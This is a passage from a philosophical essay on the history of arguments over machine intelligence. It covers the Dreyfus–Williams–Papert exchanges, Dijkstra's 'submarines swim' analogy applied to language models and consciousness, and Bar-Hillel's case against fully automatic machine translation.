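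Part of Williams's criticism concerns the special human abilities on which Dreyfus relied, such as telling the essential from the inessential. Williams points out that solving a hard problem consists largely of telling what is essential in it, so this ability is not a method for solving such problems. Saying that machines lack it amounts to saying that they can't solve hard problems, without explaining why. "Zeroing in" on a promising part of a problem is more ambiguous. It may just mean arranging the data usefully, in which case the same objection applies. Or it may mean an experience in which the pieces suddenly seem to fall into place. Perhaps no machine could have that experience, but Dreyfus does not show that a machine would need it.

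I think of this as a problem for the argument from human abilities in general.

Saying that machines lack an ability doesn't explain why they fail if the ability is just another name for success, and they may not need the ability to succeed if it is only a feeling.

Dreyfus also argued that human abilities are so bound up with a whole way of living that nobody could give a machine one of them without the rest. Williams replied that this might be an exaggeration. Even if the human world is indivisible, a machine might match the intelligent activity of some simpler animal, which would already be a "vast triumph". It might also be possible to separate some human abilities from others and produce a recognisable fragment of human intelligence. Williams thought that only detailed study of animals and partial abilities could settle this, not descriptions of what it is like to be a whole person.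 He called it absurd to demand that machines always be as intelligent as people sometimes are in order to count as intelligent at all.

Dreyfus answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 1974 that "intelligence is not a piecemeal affair". A computer that was clever at answering questions about toy blocks but had no concept of giving, needing or wanting would be "even less intelligent than a calculating idiot". Those concepts connect with so much of human life that it may be impossible to spell them out for a computer. He also complained that Williams had looked for a proof that AI was impossible, when he had explicitly denied in the book that he was offering one.

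In his reply, printed below the letter, Williams apologised for not mentioning the denial but doubted that Dreyfus had kept to it. The doubt has some basis, since Dreyfus wrote in his 1972 book that there are "in principle reasons why artificial intelligence can never be completely realized". Williams also noted that Dreyfus had again said nothing about simpler organisms, which seems to be the weakest point in Dreyfus's answer. A honeybee finds its way back to the hive without understanding gifts or promises, and if that takes some intelligence, then intelligence can exist without the whole human world. But the bee doesn't show that enough such fragments of intelligence would add up to a person, and Williams never said that they would.

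### What one instance proves

None of these writers says outright that a critic who concedes the principle has conceded the question. The concession reply is a reconstruction from Armer's continuum, Papert's insistence on degrees and Williams's fragments. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby came closest to saying that a single instance is enough. Papert quotes his review of *Computers and Thought*, in which Ashby described one machine proof "as settling forever the question whether a machine can really produce something new".

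Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. The critic claims that no machine can have a certain capacity.
2. The critic grants that some machine has it to a small degree.
3. So the claim is false, and there is no barrier of principle to machines having the capacity.
4. So the only remaining question is how much of it machines can have.

The step from 1 and 2 to 3 is valid, provided that "the capacity" means the same thing throughout. One small, leaky iron boat that floats refutes the claim that iron boats cannot float, but it doesn't show that anyone can build an iron ocean liner. Similarly, one instance proves that some machine has the capacity to some degree. Simon's forecast required some machine to have it to the human degree, which is a much stronger claim.

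Step 4 is therefore misleading. There may be a barrier of principle at some higher degree of the capacity, even though "How much?" sounds like a minor question left over after the important one. A critic can say without contradiction that machines can do a little of this but can never do as much as people.

Papert's memo also helps to show how much can still block progress once a barrier of principle is ruled out. He uses the name "Turing barriers" only for absolute barriers, which no finite machine can get past. He thought Dreyfus had overlooked more ordinary obstacles, which he calls theory, economic and people barriers, where a project lacks ideas, money or talent respectively. Only a Turing barrier is a barrier of principle in the sense used here. A working example shows that there is no Turing barrier up to the level it has reached, but the other three could still prevent further progress.

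Papert expected the economic and people barriers to matter most because of his view of intelligence. He contrasted a "faculty theory", on which intelligence comes from some special property of the brain, with an "epistemological theory", on which it comes from knowledge and definable operations on that knowledge. If the epistemological theory is right, an intelligent system has to be large, and small early programs should look stupid. Adding more knowledge and programming would then be a reasonable way forward. This is a better argument for optimism than the mere existence of a continuum, because Papert describes what the later steps would consist of. But it depends on the epistemological theory being true, and the early programs were too small to test that theory.

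### Steps that never arrive

The reply needs a further premise to get from a first instance to the human level. An obvious candidate is that each step makes the next one possible. The man in the tree shows how this can be false, since each branch lets him reach a higher one only until he runs out of branches.

Even if the premise is true, it isn't enough. Suppose the first step covers a distance of 1/2 and each later step is half as long as the one before. After n steps the total is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 15/16 after four steps and 1,023/1,024 after ten. There is always another step to take, and every step is real progress, but the total never reaches 1. If the human level is at 0.9, the fourth step passes it, but if it is at 1 or above, no number of steps will reach it.

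Feigenbaum and Feldman had pointed out that nobody had demonstrated an insurmountable hurdle along the continuum. In this example, no single step is a hurdle, but the way the steps shrink still limits how far the traveller can get.

Shrinking steps can also add up without limit, though. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, the total passes 1 at the third step and eventually passes any number, although it takes about 33,600 steps to pass 10. Both sequences begin with the same step and then slow down, so here too a slowdown alone doesn't show whether there is a limit.

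The concession reply therefore needs both a first instance and evidence that later steps are possible, do not shrink too fast, and lead in the right direction, unlike the steps of the program that improved only at arithmetic. That evidence has to come from knowing how the method works and what it has done on harder tasks.

### What counts as an instance

Ashby's example shows that even a single instance can be hard to establish. He admired a proof of the *pons asinorum*, the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. For a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC, the usual school proof draws an extra line from A to the base. Ashby's preferred proof compares the triangle with its mirror image, ACB. AB matches AC, AC matches AB, and the angle at A matches itself, so the two triangles are congruent and the angle at B equals the angle at C.

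Ashby credited this to a program by Herbert Gelernter, and wrote that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed it. Dreyfus looked into it and found that the proof went back to Pappus, in about 300 AD. Papert, who was defending Ashby, adds that Gelernter's papers don't mention the theorem at all. Marvin Minsky had proposed a set of rules for a geometry program in 1956, and somebody had tried them out by hand before any program existed. As people repeated the story, Minsky's rules became a program and the program became a computer that had invented an elegant new proof. So the example that was supposed to settle the question forever was not new and had not involved a machine. (Gelernter's program really was proving harder theorems by 1958, so Ashby could have chosen a better example.)

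More generally, adding two numbers is already adding, but a small instance of intelligence may not be intelligence. Papert himself writes that, in a certain sense, "a little intelligence is not intelligence at all but stupidity", and that a program which does just one thing well is at best like an idiot savant. Dreyfus told Williams almost the same thing six years later about the program that could only discuss blocks. Papert and Dreyfus agreed about what narrow programs were but disagreed about what researchers could make from them.

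If intelligence is partly the ability to do many different things, then a program that does one of them is not a small case of intelligence, just as one violinist is not a small orchestra. The concession reply is therefore strongest for particular capacities, such as calculating or proving theorems. Someone who grants that a machine can prove theorems must give up the claim that no machine can, but he has not granted that the machine is intelligent unless he also thinks that proving theorems is enough.

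### Whether a critic may take the concession back

Critics often concede an instance and then withdraw the concession. Papert says that however well a machine plays a game, someone can object that it was programmed and did not learn. If it did learn, they can object that it learned under artificial conditions and not by talking to people in English. He calls this *modus post ponens*, a pun on *modus ponens*, the rule that allows one to conclude Q from P and "if P then Q", because the critic postpones the conclusion indefinitely by asking for one more line of proof. People now usually call this moving the goalposts, and Armer made the same complaint about the lower bound of intelligence.

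Sometimes, however, the critic is right to withdraw the concession. Suppose a teacher agrees that a boy can add because he got twenty sums right. If she then finds that he copied the answers, she can reasonably change her mind. The correct answers were only evidence that he could add, and she now has a better explanation of them. But if she finds that he counted on his fingers, he still added, though by a method she didn't expect. She then has no good reason to change her mind, unless she had said that she was testing mental arithmetic.

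Dreyfus's treatment of the program that memorised nonsense syllables is like the case of the copied answers, because he could explain everything the program did without supposing that it had learned any language, and he could say what was missing. Objecting that a machine doesn't do a job the way people do is more like complaining about the fingers. Papert makes this point about recognising faces, where the question was whether a program could do the same job, possibly by a different method. A critic who also requires the human method should say so before the machine succeeds.

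It also helps to apply the new requirement to people, as Papert did with Dreyfus's example of the racing bet. He uses the term "superhuman human fallacy" for the mistake of crediting people with powers they lack. He also accuses Dreyfus of using "intelligence" to mean something close to infallibility when arguing that digital machines cannot be intelligent, but ordinary human intelligence when criticising actual research.

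Dreyfus did move checkers from one of his categories to a harder one. In 1965 he listed it among the simple formal activities, which computers could handle. The 1972 book keeps nim and tic-tac-toe in that category but drops checkers, and it cites Samuel's checkers program as a case where rules of thumb work "to some extent" in the complex formal area. This was probably an honest correction. Papert had shown in the meantime that no computer could search checkers as deeply as Dreyfus had supposed, and Dreyfus thanks him in the acknowledgements. But the change matters to the argument because it turned the success of checkers programs from an example of how well machines do in an easy area into an example of partial success in a hard one.

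### What Dreyfus himself conceded

Dreyfus conceded a lot from the start. The summary of the 1965 report says that two of the four areas "can therefore be programmed", and Dreyfus also allowed that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem if the data and the rules are explicit. By 1972 he was describing complex formal activities as "in principle reproducible but in fact intractable". The concession reply succeeds for these activities, because there is no barrier of principle and the dispute is only about time, memory and ingenuity.

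He did not concede the non-formal area, where he thought it impossible in principle to use discrete techniques "to reproduce directly adult behavior". The words "directly" and "adult" limit his claim. Dreyfus raises the possibility that a computer might start like a child and learn its way to intelligence, and says that the question goes beyond the psychology and computing of his time. He doubted that it would work, because Jean Piaget's studies of children suggested to him that learning needs the same abilities as mature intelligence. But he says that he directed his arguments at attempts to program a fully formed mind, which he compares to Athena, who was born an adult in the Greek myth.

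The dispute then depends on whether anyone can make the non-formal area explicit. Dreyfus thought not, because nobody can write down the rules by which people decide, for example, what counts as a game. Papert answers with a thought experiment about a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks, using a program nobody has a copy of. Observers would soon find rough descriptions of how it chooses, but they might never find the exact rule, and they might even conclude that "computers cannot be simulated by programs". They would be wrong, because the computer is running a program, but its instructions refer to locations in memory rather than to cubes and edges. Similarly, people may be unable to state a rule for games in terms of players and prizes even if there is an exact description of what happens in their brains.

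This shows that failing to write down the rules is poor evidence that no program could do the job, though it leaves open whether such a description exists and whether anyone could find it.

Dreyfus makes his most damaging concession in a parenthesis. He assumes that there is no reason in principle why one could not build an artificial agent with a body, "if one used components sufficiently like those which make up a human being", but he denies that a digital computer could control it. In his review for The New York Review of Books, Williams argued that Dreyfus did not see how much his "offhand concessions to science may have cost him". He reasoned that if people can construct an artificial organism, as opposed to growing one from living material, then they understand it, and so know which physical differences produce which differences in behaviour. In that case, its structure probably matters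 and its material does not. And if they know the structure, it is unclear why they could not in principle model it on a digital computer, even if the original was not digital.

The first of these steps is doubtful. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Williams tries to exclude such cases by distinguishing constructing from growing, but many ways of making things fall between the two. Someone who sets up a process may have little idea why its product behaves as it does. But this weakness doesn't help Dreyfus much, because if people can make intelligent things without understanding them, the lack of a theory of intelligence is less of an obstacle than he supposed.

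The philosopher John Haugeland raised a different objection in the same exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books. He argued that Williams assumed the brain is a system of parts, each with its own job. The brain obviously has cells, but the walls between them may keep the cells alive without marking any division of labour in thinking. Haugeland suggested that the brain's "parts" and "processes" may blend into one another so thoroughly that no digital computer could simulate the brain, even in principle. Williams replied that it would be rash to rule this out, but that it would apply to most living things, not only to people. He also asked whether it left any room for understanding organisms well enough to make them.

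Haugeland's suggestion would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to explain thinking by listing the parts of the brain and their jobs, but it is less clear that it prevents simulation. Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes that have no special role in the weather, and their computers can still predict rain. A simulation could divide the brain just as arbitrarily, if the equations were known and the boxes were small enough. Dreyfus had already allowed that a computer could solve such equations in principle, and called the idea hopeless only in practice.

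The question is then what "sufficiently like" means. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later described a rival approach to AI that tries to model the brain instead of the mind's symbolic representations, and researchers usually run such models on digital computers. If a simulated nerve cell is sufficiently like a real one, the parenthesis covers the machines that Dreyfus wanted to exclude. If it isn't, he needs a reason why the difference affects behaviour, since a simulated calculator gives the same sums as a real one. His reason in the 1972 book is that human needs are indeterminate until something satisfies them, whereas a digital machine is always in a determinate state. Papert had already called this kind of argument a pun. The letter x in an equation is a definite mark, but it can stand for a number that nobody has worked out yet.

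## Whether submarines swim: the analogy and what it can show

Armer thought nobody had to decide whether a lorry or a mule really transports things. Many people take the same view of whether machines think, and they usually make the point by comparing the question to "Can submarines swim?" The best-known source of this submarine analogy is a talk by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra.

### Dijkstra's sentence and its setting

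Dijkstra gave *The threats to computing science* (1984) as a talk at a regional conference of the Association for Computing Machinery in Austin, Texas. He began by observing that computer scientists everywhere wrote in English and used the same few machines and programming languages, yet one could usually tell at a glance which country a paper came from. He argued that the field had started without a clear idea of its subject, so each society's demands easily shaped it.

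Dijkstra blamed the founders for some of this confusion. He called John von Neumann's analogies between computers and brains "worthy of a medieval thinker". Turing had looked for a way to settle whether machines can think, a question Dijkstra said we now know to be "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". The comparison is an aside, and he gives no argument for it before moving on to the numerical mathematicians, who had treated computers as their own tools, and to the unreliable hardware of the early years.

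In that setting "relevant" means relevant to computing science, whose main task, Dijkstra thought, was to design programs without getting lost in their complexity. Later in the talk he calls it a "dogma" that machines can do whatever people do, only better and cheaper, and he likens people's hopes for computers to the search for the elixir of youth and the philosopher's stone. Dreyfus had made much the same complaint in 1965, also by comparison with alchemy. Dijkstra shared some of the doubts about AI that people quote him to dismiss.

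People who cite Dijkstra often misquote him too. In a November 2025 discussion on the forum Hacker News about whether language models think, the user Symmetry had him saying that the question about computers is "no more interesting than" the one about submarines. In the version at the head of Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine*, the first question is "like" the second. These small changes matter because a question can be irrelevant to writing good programs and still interest a philosopher, or anyone who wonders whether it is wrong to switch a machine off. Dijkstra's own word, "relevant", at least makes a reader ask what the question is supposed to be relevant to.

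### Why planes fly and submarines don't swim

In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in the 2003 edition of their widely used AI textbook, Russell and Norvig note that most English speakers agree that aeroplanes fly but deny that submarines swim. This is because "swim" has come to mean moving through water by moving parts of the body, while "fly" has no such restriction. This difference in usage doesn't affect the work of aeronautical and naval engineers, or the people who use what they build. They thought that English speakers had not yet settled on a meaning for "think", because thinking machines had been a practical possibility for only about fifty years.

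They correctly add in a footnote that the Russian equivalent of "swim" does apply to ships. Russian speakers use the verbs *plyt'* and *plavat'* for people swimming, logs drifting and ships sailing. English speakers once used "swim" for floating objects too, though the usage has since changed. In the King James Bible of 1611, the prophet Elisha throws a stick into the Jordan and an axe head rises to the surface, "and the iron did swim".

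In the Hacker News thread, oergiR suggested that the English verb "swim" needs a living subject. Russell and Norvig's account seems better, because English speakers say that a robotic fish swims but not that a diver holding on to an underwater scooter does. Robotic fish are also an exception to the rule that engineers needn't care how a machine moves. People build them partly because a fish's way of moving lets it turn more sharply than a vessel with a propeller.

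In *Powers and Prospects* (1996), the linguist Noam Chomsky makes the stronger claim that whether a computer is really playing chess or translating Chinese is a question of decision, not fact. He compares it to the question of whether aeroplanes fly, since both are about whether to stretch the ordinary use of a word. Fooling people into taking a submarine for a whale would not show whether submarines swim.

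Chomsky says that Turing held this view. *Fair play for machines* (2013), a blog post, objects that Turing cared a great deal about thinking machines, and hid the machine in his conversational test so that prejudice would not count against it. Miłkowski (2022) interprets the test as conceptual engineering, the deliberate replacement of a concept with a better one, in which earlier usage has no authority. On both readings, Turing did more than remark that usage was unsettled. He also predicted, as The New Atlantis emphasises, that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, though in 2026 they should still expect it.

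People now use the analogy to dismiss the question of whether machines think as verbal, to say that only performance matters, and to argue that because machines work differently from people, they don't think. The first and last uses are incompatible, because someone who says that the question has no answer cannot also say that machines don't think.

### Testing whether the dispute is verbal

The philosopher David Chalmers recommends testing whether a dispute is verbal by forbidding the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement is left. If two people who disagree about whether a submarine swims can't use the word "swim", they will still agree that it travels at twenty knots, has a propeller and doesn't flap, so their dispute is verbal.

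A dispute about whether a language model thinks differs because two people who stop using the word "think" may still disagree about whether the model can solve a problem unlike any in its training text, whether it worked out an answer or recalled it, and whether it feels anything. Experiments can help with at least the first two questions. The dispute is therefore partly verbal, and the analogy is a useful reminder to deal with that part first. In the forum thread, educasean does this by asking what a thinking thing could do that language models can't.

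Dropping one disputed word may only move the dispute to another. Digital Humanities Now's *Unreasonable Effectiveness* (2026) summarises an essay by Salvaggio, who complains that scholars are fixated on proving that language models do something "akin to thought", and argues that this is not what makes the models important. Salvaggio also claims that the models transform text and do not write it, which seems to restart the same dispute over the verb "write". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Yildirim and Paul, who try coining a term instead. They credit the models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections good enough for useful predictions, but not with the grounded understanding that people have. The new term avoids an argument about the word "knowledge", but the claim that the models lack grounded understanding still needs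 evidence.

### Testing whether only performance matters

Bryson (2026), in *Submarines, Swimming, and Confident Wrong Answers*, quotes Dijkstra accurately and applies the quotation to the question of whether a language model "really" understands anything. Bryson, who writes for an IT consultancy, finds that debate old and boring and would rather ask what the models reliably do and how they fail, which is good advice for anyone deciding whether to buy one.

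*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) gives a different reason for focusing on performance. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots" because the models combine pieces of language according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. The paper accepts that the label captures a real difference between models and people, but warns that it may lead people to underestimate the models and so be more exposed to the risks. It recommends asking whether a model's reasoning is "human-level" rather than "human-like".

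Rapaport (2026), Hauser's opponent in the argument about calculators, thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent. This puts too much weight on our reactions, which can be wrong about what a machine can do. Russell and Norvig mention that ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turned people's remarks into questions, fooled some of the people who talked to it. Anyone who took ELIZA to be intelligent and asked it for legal advice would have discovered the mistake.

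The larger difficulty is that "performance" covers both what a machine has done and what it will do. A stopped clock and a working one may both show the right time at noon, and someone who can look only once will learn more by opening the cases than by reading the dials. How a language model works is likewise evidence about how it will do on new tasks, so a buyer who cares only about performance still has a reason to ask about it. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that models come close to people in judging whether sentences are acceptable and do better than people on grammatical agreement, though they represent language in strikingly different ways. It also reports high scores that drop quickly when the test material comes from outside the training domain.

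Descartes treated performance as evidence of what lies behind it. In a passage that *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) quotes, he allows that machines might do some things as well as people or better, but says they would fail at others, and that these failures would reveal that they did not act from knowledge. He thought of reason as a "universal instrument", whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each kind of action. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that language models are the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across many domains, and that this success goes beyond memorising. By Descartes's standard, that success is evidence that they act from knowledge. The submarine analogy allows no such evidence, because a submarine's speed and range have no bearing on whether it swims.

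### Manner, result and origin

A woman who takes the ferry to Calais has crossed the Channel but hasn't swum it, because crossing depends only on the result, while swimming depends on how it is done. To sort other verbs, one can ask whether somebody could achieve the full result without having done the thing. Nintil points out that swimming usually means moving one's limbs to get through water. Given that meaning, "Can submarines swim?" is a good question, but the answer is uninteresting. They can't, because they have no limbs.

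To conclude from this that machines don't think, one must assume that "think" is like "swim" and not like "fly". *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) comes close to assuming this. It grants that larger models are better than small ones at questions with several steps, and that people may see this as a rudimentary form of reasoning, but it prefers to call it statistical inference, which is not guaranteed to be correct. In one of its examples, a model compares the brain to a computer, and the paper says the model is relying on analogies from its training text.

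This is weak as an argument about manner. Statisticians make statistical inferences, and presumably they are thinking when they do. Most human reasoning is not guaranteed to be correct either, and most people who compare the brain to a computer got the idea from someone else. Human thinking also takes several forms. The chess player whom Newell and Simon recorded first noticed a rook and then counted out moves, and both the noticing and the counting seem to be thinking. A critic who excludes machines because of their manner has to say which feature all these forms share and machines lack.

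Still, producing the right result isn't enough to count as thinking. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length. Nobody will ever build it, because if the person talking to it chooses among a thousand remarks at each turn, a ten-turn conversation can go 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, ways. But most people would say that the machine only looks things up, however well it converses. So the word "think" does seem to restrict how replies are produced, though it may exclude little besides a giant table of stored answers.

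*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) answers Stoljar and Zhang's argument that language models don't think because whatever thinks is rational and language models are not. It replies that an irrational model would still be a thinker, just a bad one. A harder case is a model to which standards of rationality, as with a rock, don't apply at all. Even then, the model might think by association, as when a smell brings back a holiday, without drawing inferences. The paper suggests that if language models think, this is the only way they do it. That may be too restrictive, but machines could still think in their own way, as aeroplanes fly without flapping.

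Some words depend on a thing's properties or origin rather than on how something is done or what it achieves. Russell and Norvig point out that chemists accepted Friedrich Wöhler's artificial urea as urea because it had the right properties. But a perfect chemical copy of Château Latour is not Château Latour, because it comes from the wrong place, and a perfect copy of a Picasso is not a Picasso. Russell and Norvig think convention decides whether behaviour or origin counts, and that there is no convention yet for artificial minds.

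### Whether anyone is at home

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accuses Turing of starting with an equivocation between what a machine can do, which is observable, and thinking, which is an internal state. If he is right, no performance can guarantee that a machine thinks, just as a good actor can do everything that a person in pain does without being in pain.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two famous arguments that language models lack understanding, and says the field remains "deeply divided". In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book for manipulating the symbols. In Bender and Koller's argument, an octopus listens in on the messages between two people on separate islands, learns their patterns and starts to impersonate one of them. The impersonation works for small talk but fails when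 the other islander asks for help against a bear.

The two arguments differ more than they seem to. Searle's man gives perfect answers, so nothing he writes could show that he fails to understand, whereas the octopus's answers do reveal its failure. Bender and Koller are therefore partly making a claim about performance, which researchers can test on new models. Current models do give sensible advice about bears, although they were trained on a good deal of text about bears and the octopus had seen none. These results don't affect Searle's claim, which is therefore harder to refute but also harder to learn from.

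*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with substantial "functional understanding" in bounded domains because they generalise systematically and reason in several steps. It denies that they have the embodiment, continuous learning and stable internal state that human-like, experiential understanding would need. It faults people who treat fluent performance as proof of experience and those who treat next-word prediction as proof that there is no understanding of any kind.

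The submarine analogy is weakest when applied to experience. Nobody is wronged whether or not we say that submarines swim. But surgeons sometimes operate on patients who have been given a paralysing drug, and on rare occasions the other drugs fail and the patient is awake and in pain. Whether this is happening is a question of fact that matters enormously, and the patient's outward behaviour gives no clue to the answer. If a machine could suffer, someone who dismissed the question as one of vocabulary would be making the same kind of mistake as a surgeon who said that "awake" was just a word.

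Russell and Norvig write that most AI researchers don't care whether people call a program's intelligence real or simulated, and immediately add that all AI researchers should be concerned with the ethical implications of their work. It is hard to hold both attitudes if real minds can suffer and simulated ones can't, and Russell and Norvig don't fully address this problem.

Turing's reply, which they endorse, was that we have no direct evidence of what goes on in other people's minds either. We rely on a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected people to extend it to machines that talked well enough. He did not deny that consciousness was mysterious, but he thought we need not solve the mystery before answering his own question.

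But there is also evidence for the convention. Other people have brains like ours and the same ancestry, and as babies they cried when hurt, before they had learned a word for pain. A language model learns from text in which people describe their pain, so it is likely to produce such descriptions whether or not it feels any. If the descriptions are equally likely either way, then by Bayes's rule they don't change the probability that the model feels pain.

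A better reply concedes that the analogy covers only thinking. Dijkstra's sentence is about thinking, and one can regard "think" as a loose word without saying the same of "feel". The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness* argues that intelligence, at least of the question-and-answer kind, is separable from consciousness to some degree. If so, researchers can study what a machine does and ask separately whether it feels anything. The analogy then survives, but it doesn't address whether machines feel, which is the morally important question. Claiming that there is no fact about feeling either would require a theory of consciousness, which the analogy doesn't provide.

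Some people stretch the submarine analogy to cover consciousness. In April 2026, forum user fred256 responded to a paper arguing that language models will never be conscious by posting Dijkstra's sentence. Another user, rstuart4133, complained that the paper never defined consciousness. That is a fairer objection, though doctors were treating pain long before anyone could define it. That June, Ted Chiang treated the question as having a clear answer in his Atlantic essay "No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious". Harnad questioned a chatbot about the essay in *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*.

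The 2013 post about Turing treats the moral question as one of fairness to machines. It points out that everyone considered Ken Jennings intelligent for winning at the quiz show Jeopardy!, and that IBM's Watson then beat him. It concludes that people should treat Watson as intelligent and recognize what machines contribute. The claim about intelligence has some force if "intelligent" means good at quizzes. But Jennings's wins also suggested that he could read a newspaper or plan a journey, which Watson's win did not suggest about Watson. The respect people owe Jennings also doesn't depend on how well he did in the contest.

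### What the analogy does to the other two arguments

If English speakers began to say that submarines swim, what submarines can do would not change. Likewise, a critic who agrees that machines think, but only because people have begun to use the word that way, has conceded nothing about what machines can do. The concession reply does not work against him, because it depends on "think" having the same meaning in his denial and his concession, and the meaning has changed.

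Russell and Norvig's definition of AI makes it possible in principle, but doesn't settle the question people were arguing about. They define AI as the quest for the best agent program on a given computer. A computer with k bits of storage can hold exactly 2ᵏ different programs, so one could in theory test them all and keep the best. AI is therefore possible by definition. But with k = 10 there are only 1,024 programs, and the best of them will almost certainly be useless.

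The concession reply works better when whether a verb applies depends on the result, as with proving a theorem, than when it depends on how the result was achieved. In the second case, a critic can consistently accept the result and still refuse to use the verb.

How people use the word "think" does not affect the tree objection, which concerns what machines will be able to do. Russell and Norvig define "weak AI" as the hypothesis that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and "strong AI" as the hypothesis that machines that do so are really thinking. The submarine analogy is about strong AI, while Dreyfus's doubts in 1965 were about how far existing methods would get toward weak AI.

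Russell and Norvig seem to recognise this, since they answer Dreyfus with arguments about methods, as the tree objection requires, and not with the submarine analogy. They say that his criticism applies to one way of programming computers, with explicit logical rules and no learning, and that newer methods had dealt partly or wholly with the problems he and his brother raised. For example, the brothers had said that neural networks could not learn without a human trainer, but researchers had since developed methods that let them. Russell and Norvig also complain that Dreyfus says the right move just pops into a chess grandmaster's head without explaining how.

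Around 1620 the Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel demonstrated a submersible rowing boat on the Thames. Because it was propelled by oars, it came closer to swimming than a modern submarine does. But to judge whether boats like it would one day cross an ocean under water, people needed to know how the crew would breathe and how long they could row.

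## Translation and common sense: early successes that stalled

Dreyfus surveyed four lines of research in 1965 and thought translation had the earliest success and "the most unequivocal failure" of the four. It was also the only one whose problems a critic had already explained in detail. Programs could convert words, but choosing the right word often required knowledge of the world, which nobody knew how to supply. Researchers met the same obstacle around 1970 with a program that conversed about toy blocks, and again from 1984 in a project to write down common sense by hand.

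### The mechanical dictionary

A mechanical dictionary looks up each word or phrase of a text and replaces it with an equivalent in another language. The idea is older than the digital computer. Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, traces it to two 1933 patents, one French and one Russian. The French inventor, Georges Artsrouni, called his device a "Mechanical Brain", but it only stored entries on a broad band of paper and retrieved them with an electric motor.

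Anthony Oettinger of Harvard produced the first working mechanical dictionary in 1954. In January of that year, IBM and Georgetown University showed a Russian-English translation program to the press in New York, and the demonstration made the front pages the next day. Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the program had 250 words and six grammar rules. A rule might swap two words, or choose between two English equivalents by checking a code on a neighbouring word. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that machines might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

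Because the designers chose the 250 words and the sentences, they could leave out most words with several meanings, which are the main difficulty in translation. Oettinger (1963) later wrote that the idea of fully automatic, high-quality translation had "blossomed like a vigorous weed", planted by propagandists and fed by the wishful thinking of people who wanted to use it.

### The box in the pen

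Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the logician whom Dreyfus credits with identifying the first-step fallacy, was MIT's first full-time researcher on machine translation. He was never very hopeful about literature. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954), he wrote that translating a novel takes imagination and knowledge of the author's life and society, though he still had hopes for technical prose. By the time of his *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1959), written for the US Office of Naval Research, he thought it unreasonable to aim for fully automatic, high-quality translation. Researchers had solved only the simplest problems, he said, and the few remaining were very hard.

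His best-known argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). In its example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and a play enclosure for small children. Every English reader takes it to mean the enclosure. A translator into French has to choose between the meanings, because French has a different word for each (*stylo* and *parc*).

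Grammar doesn't help a program choose between the two meanings of "pen", because both are nouns and fit the same place in the sentence. The dictionary lists both. The word "toy" suggests children, but that isn't enough to pick out the playpen, since children also have toy pens and pens come in boxes. Two facts settle the meaning: a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, and a thing can't be inside something smaller than itself. No dictionary or grammar of the time contained either fact.

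Many researchers expected that more context would solve such problems. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had suggested that anyone who could see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word could decide its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers, for whom the author wrote the text. An author can write a whole book without mentioning that boxes are bigger than pens, because readers already know it.

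He added an example against methods that look for related words nearby. "The pen was in the inkstand" is about a writing pen, but "The inkstand was in the pen" is probably about a playpen. The two sentences contain the same words, so a method that only checks which words occur together must give "pen" the same meaning in both, and will get one of them wrong.

When Bar-Hillel put this to his colleagues, they asked why one couldn't just give the machine the knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which was "utterly chimerical" and hardly worth discussing. He argued that the facts people know are in a sense infinite, because someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People work these facts out when they need them. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might make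 the same inferences, but said nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to do so when a person would.

This is the weak part of his case. A program that can compare two numbers can handle the infinity of facts, and the lack of a serious proposal in 1960 is poor evidence that there would never be one. Yet he claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could determine the meaning of "pen".

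Bar-Hillel's explanation of why researchers felt so close to success is better. By his count, a twenty-word Russian sentence in which twelve or thirteen words have more than one English rendering has a few tens of thousands of possible translations. If a program settles all but four of those words, and each of the four has three renderings, 3⁴, or 81, translations remain. The program has eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities, so the job looks nearly finished. But about a third of the ambiguous words are still unsettled, and guessing at them would get the whole sentence right about once in 81 attempts. Bar-Hillel doubted that any method of the time could safely leave fewer than five or six words unsettled.

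He called this mistake the "80% fallacy", a phrase he borrowed from earlier writers. He thought that the last 20% of the work takes many times the effort of the first 80%, and that a few per cent can't be done with any amount of effort. His view combines the two possibilities that Dreyfus later set against each other, that the work gets steadily harder and that progress stops altogether.

Bar-Hillel thought sentences like the one about the pen might be rare in scientific papers, but as long as they sometimes occurred, a human editor would have to check the output. He wanted researchers to accept this and build systems in which machines and people shared the work.

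### Sixteen million dollars

Dreyfus reports that five US government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on translation research in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary. They mainly gained a better idea of how complicated language is. Oettinger's laboratory at Harvard gave up its work on Russian and turned to English syntax.

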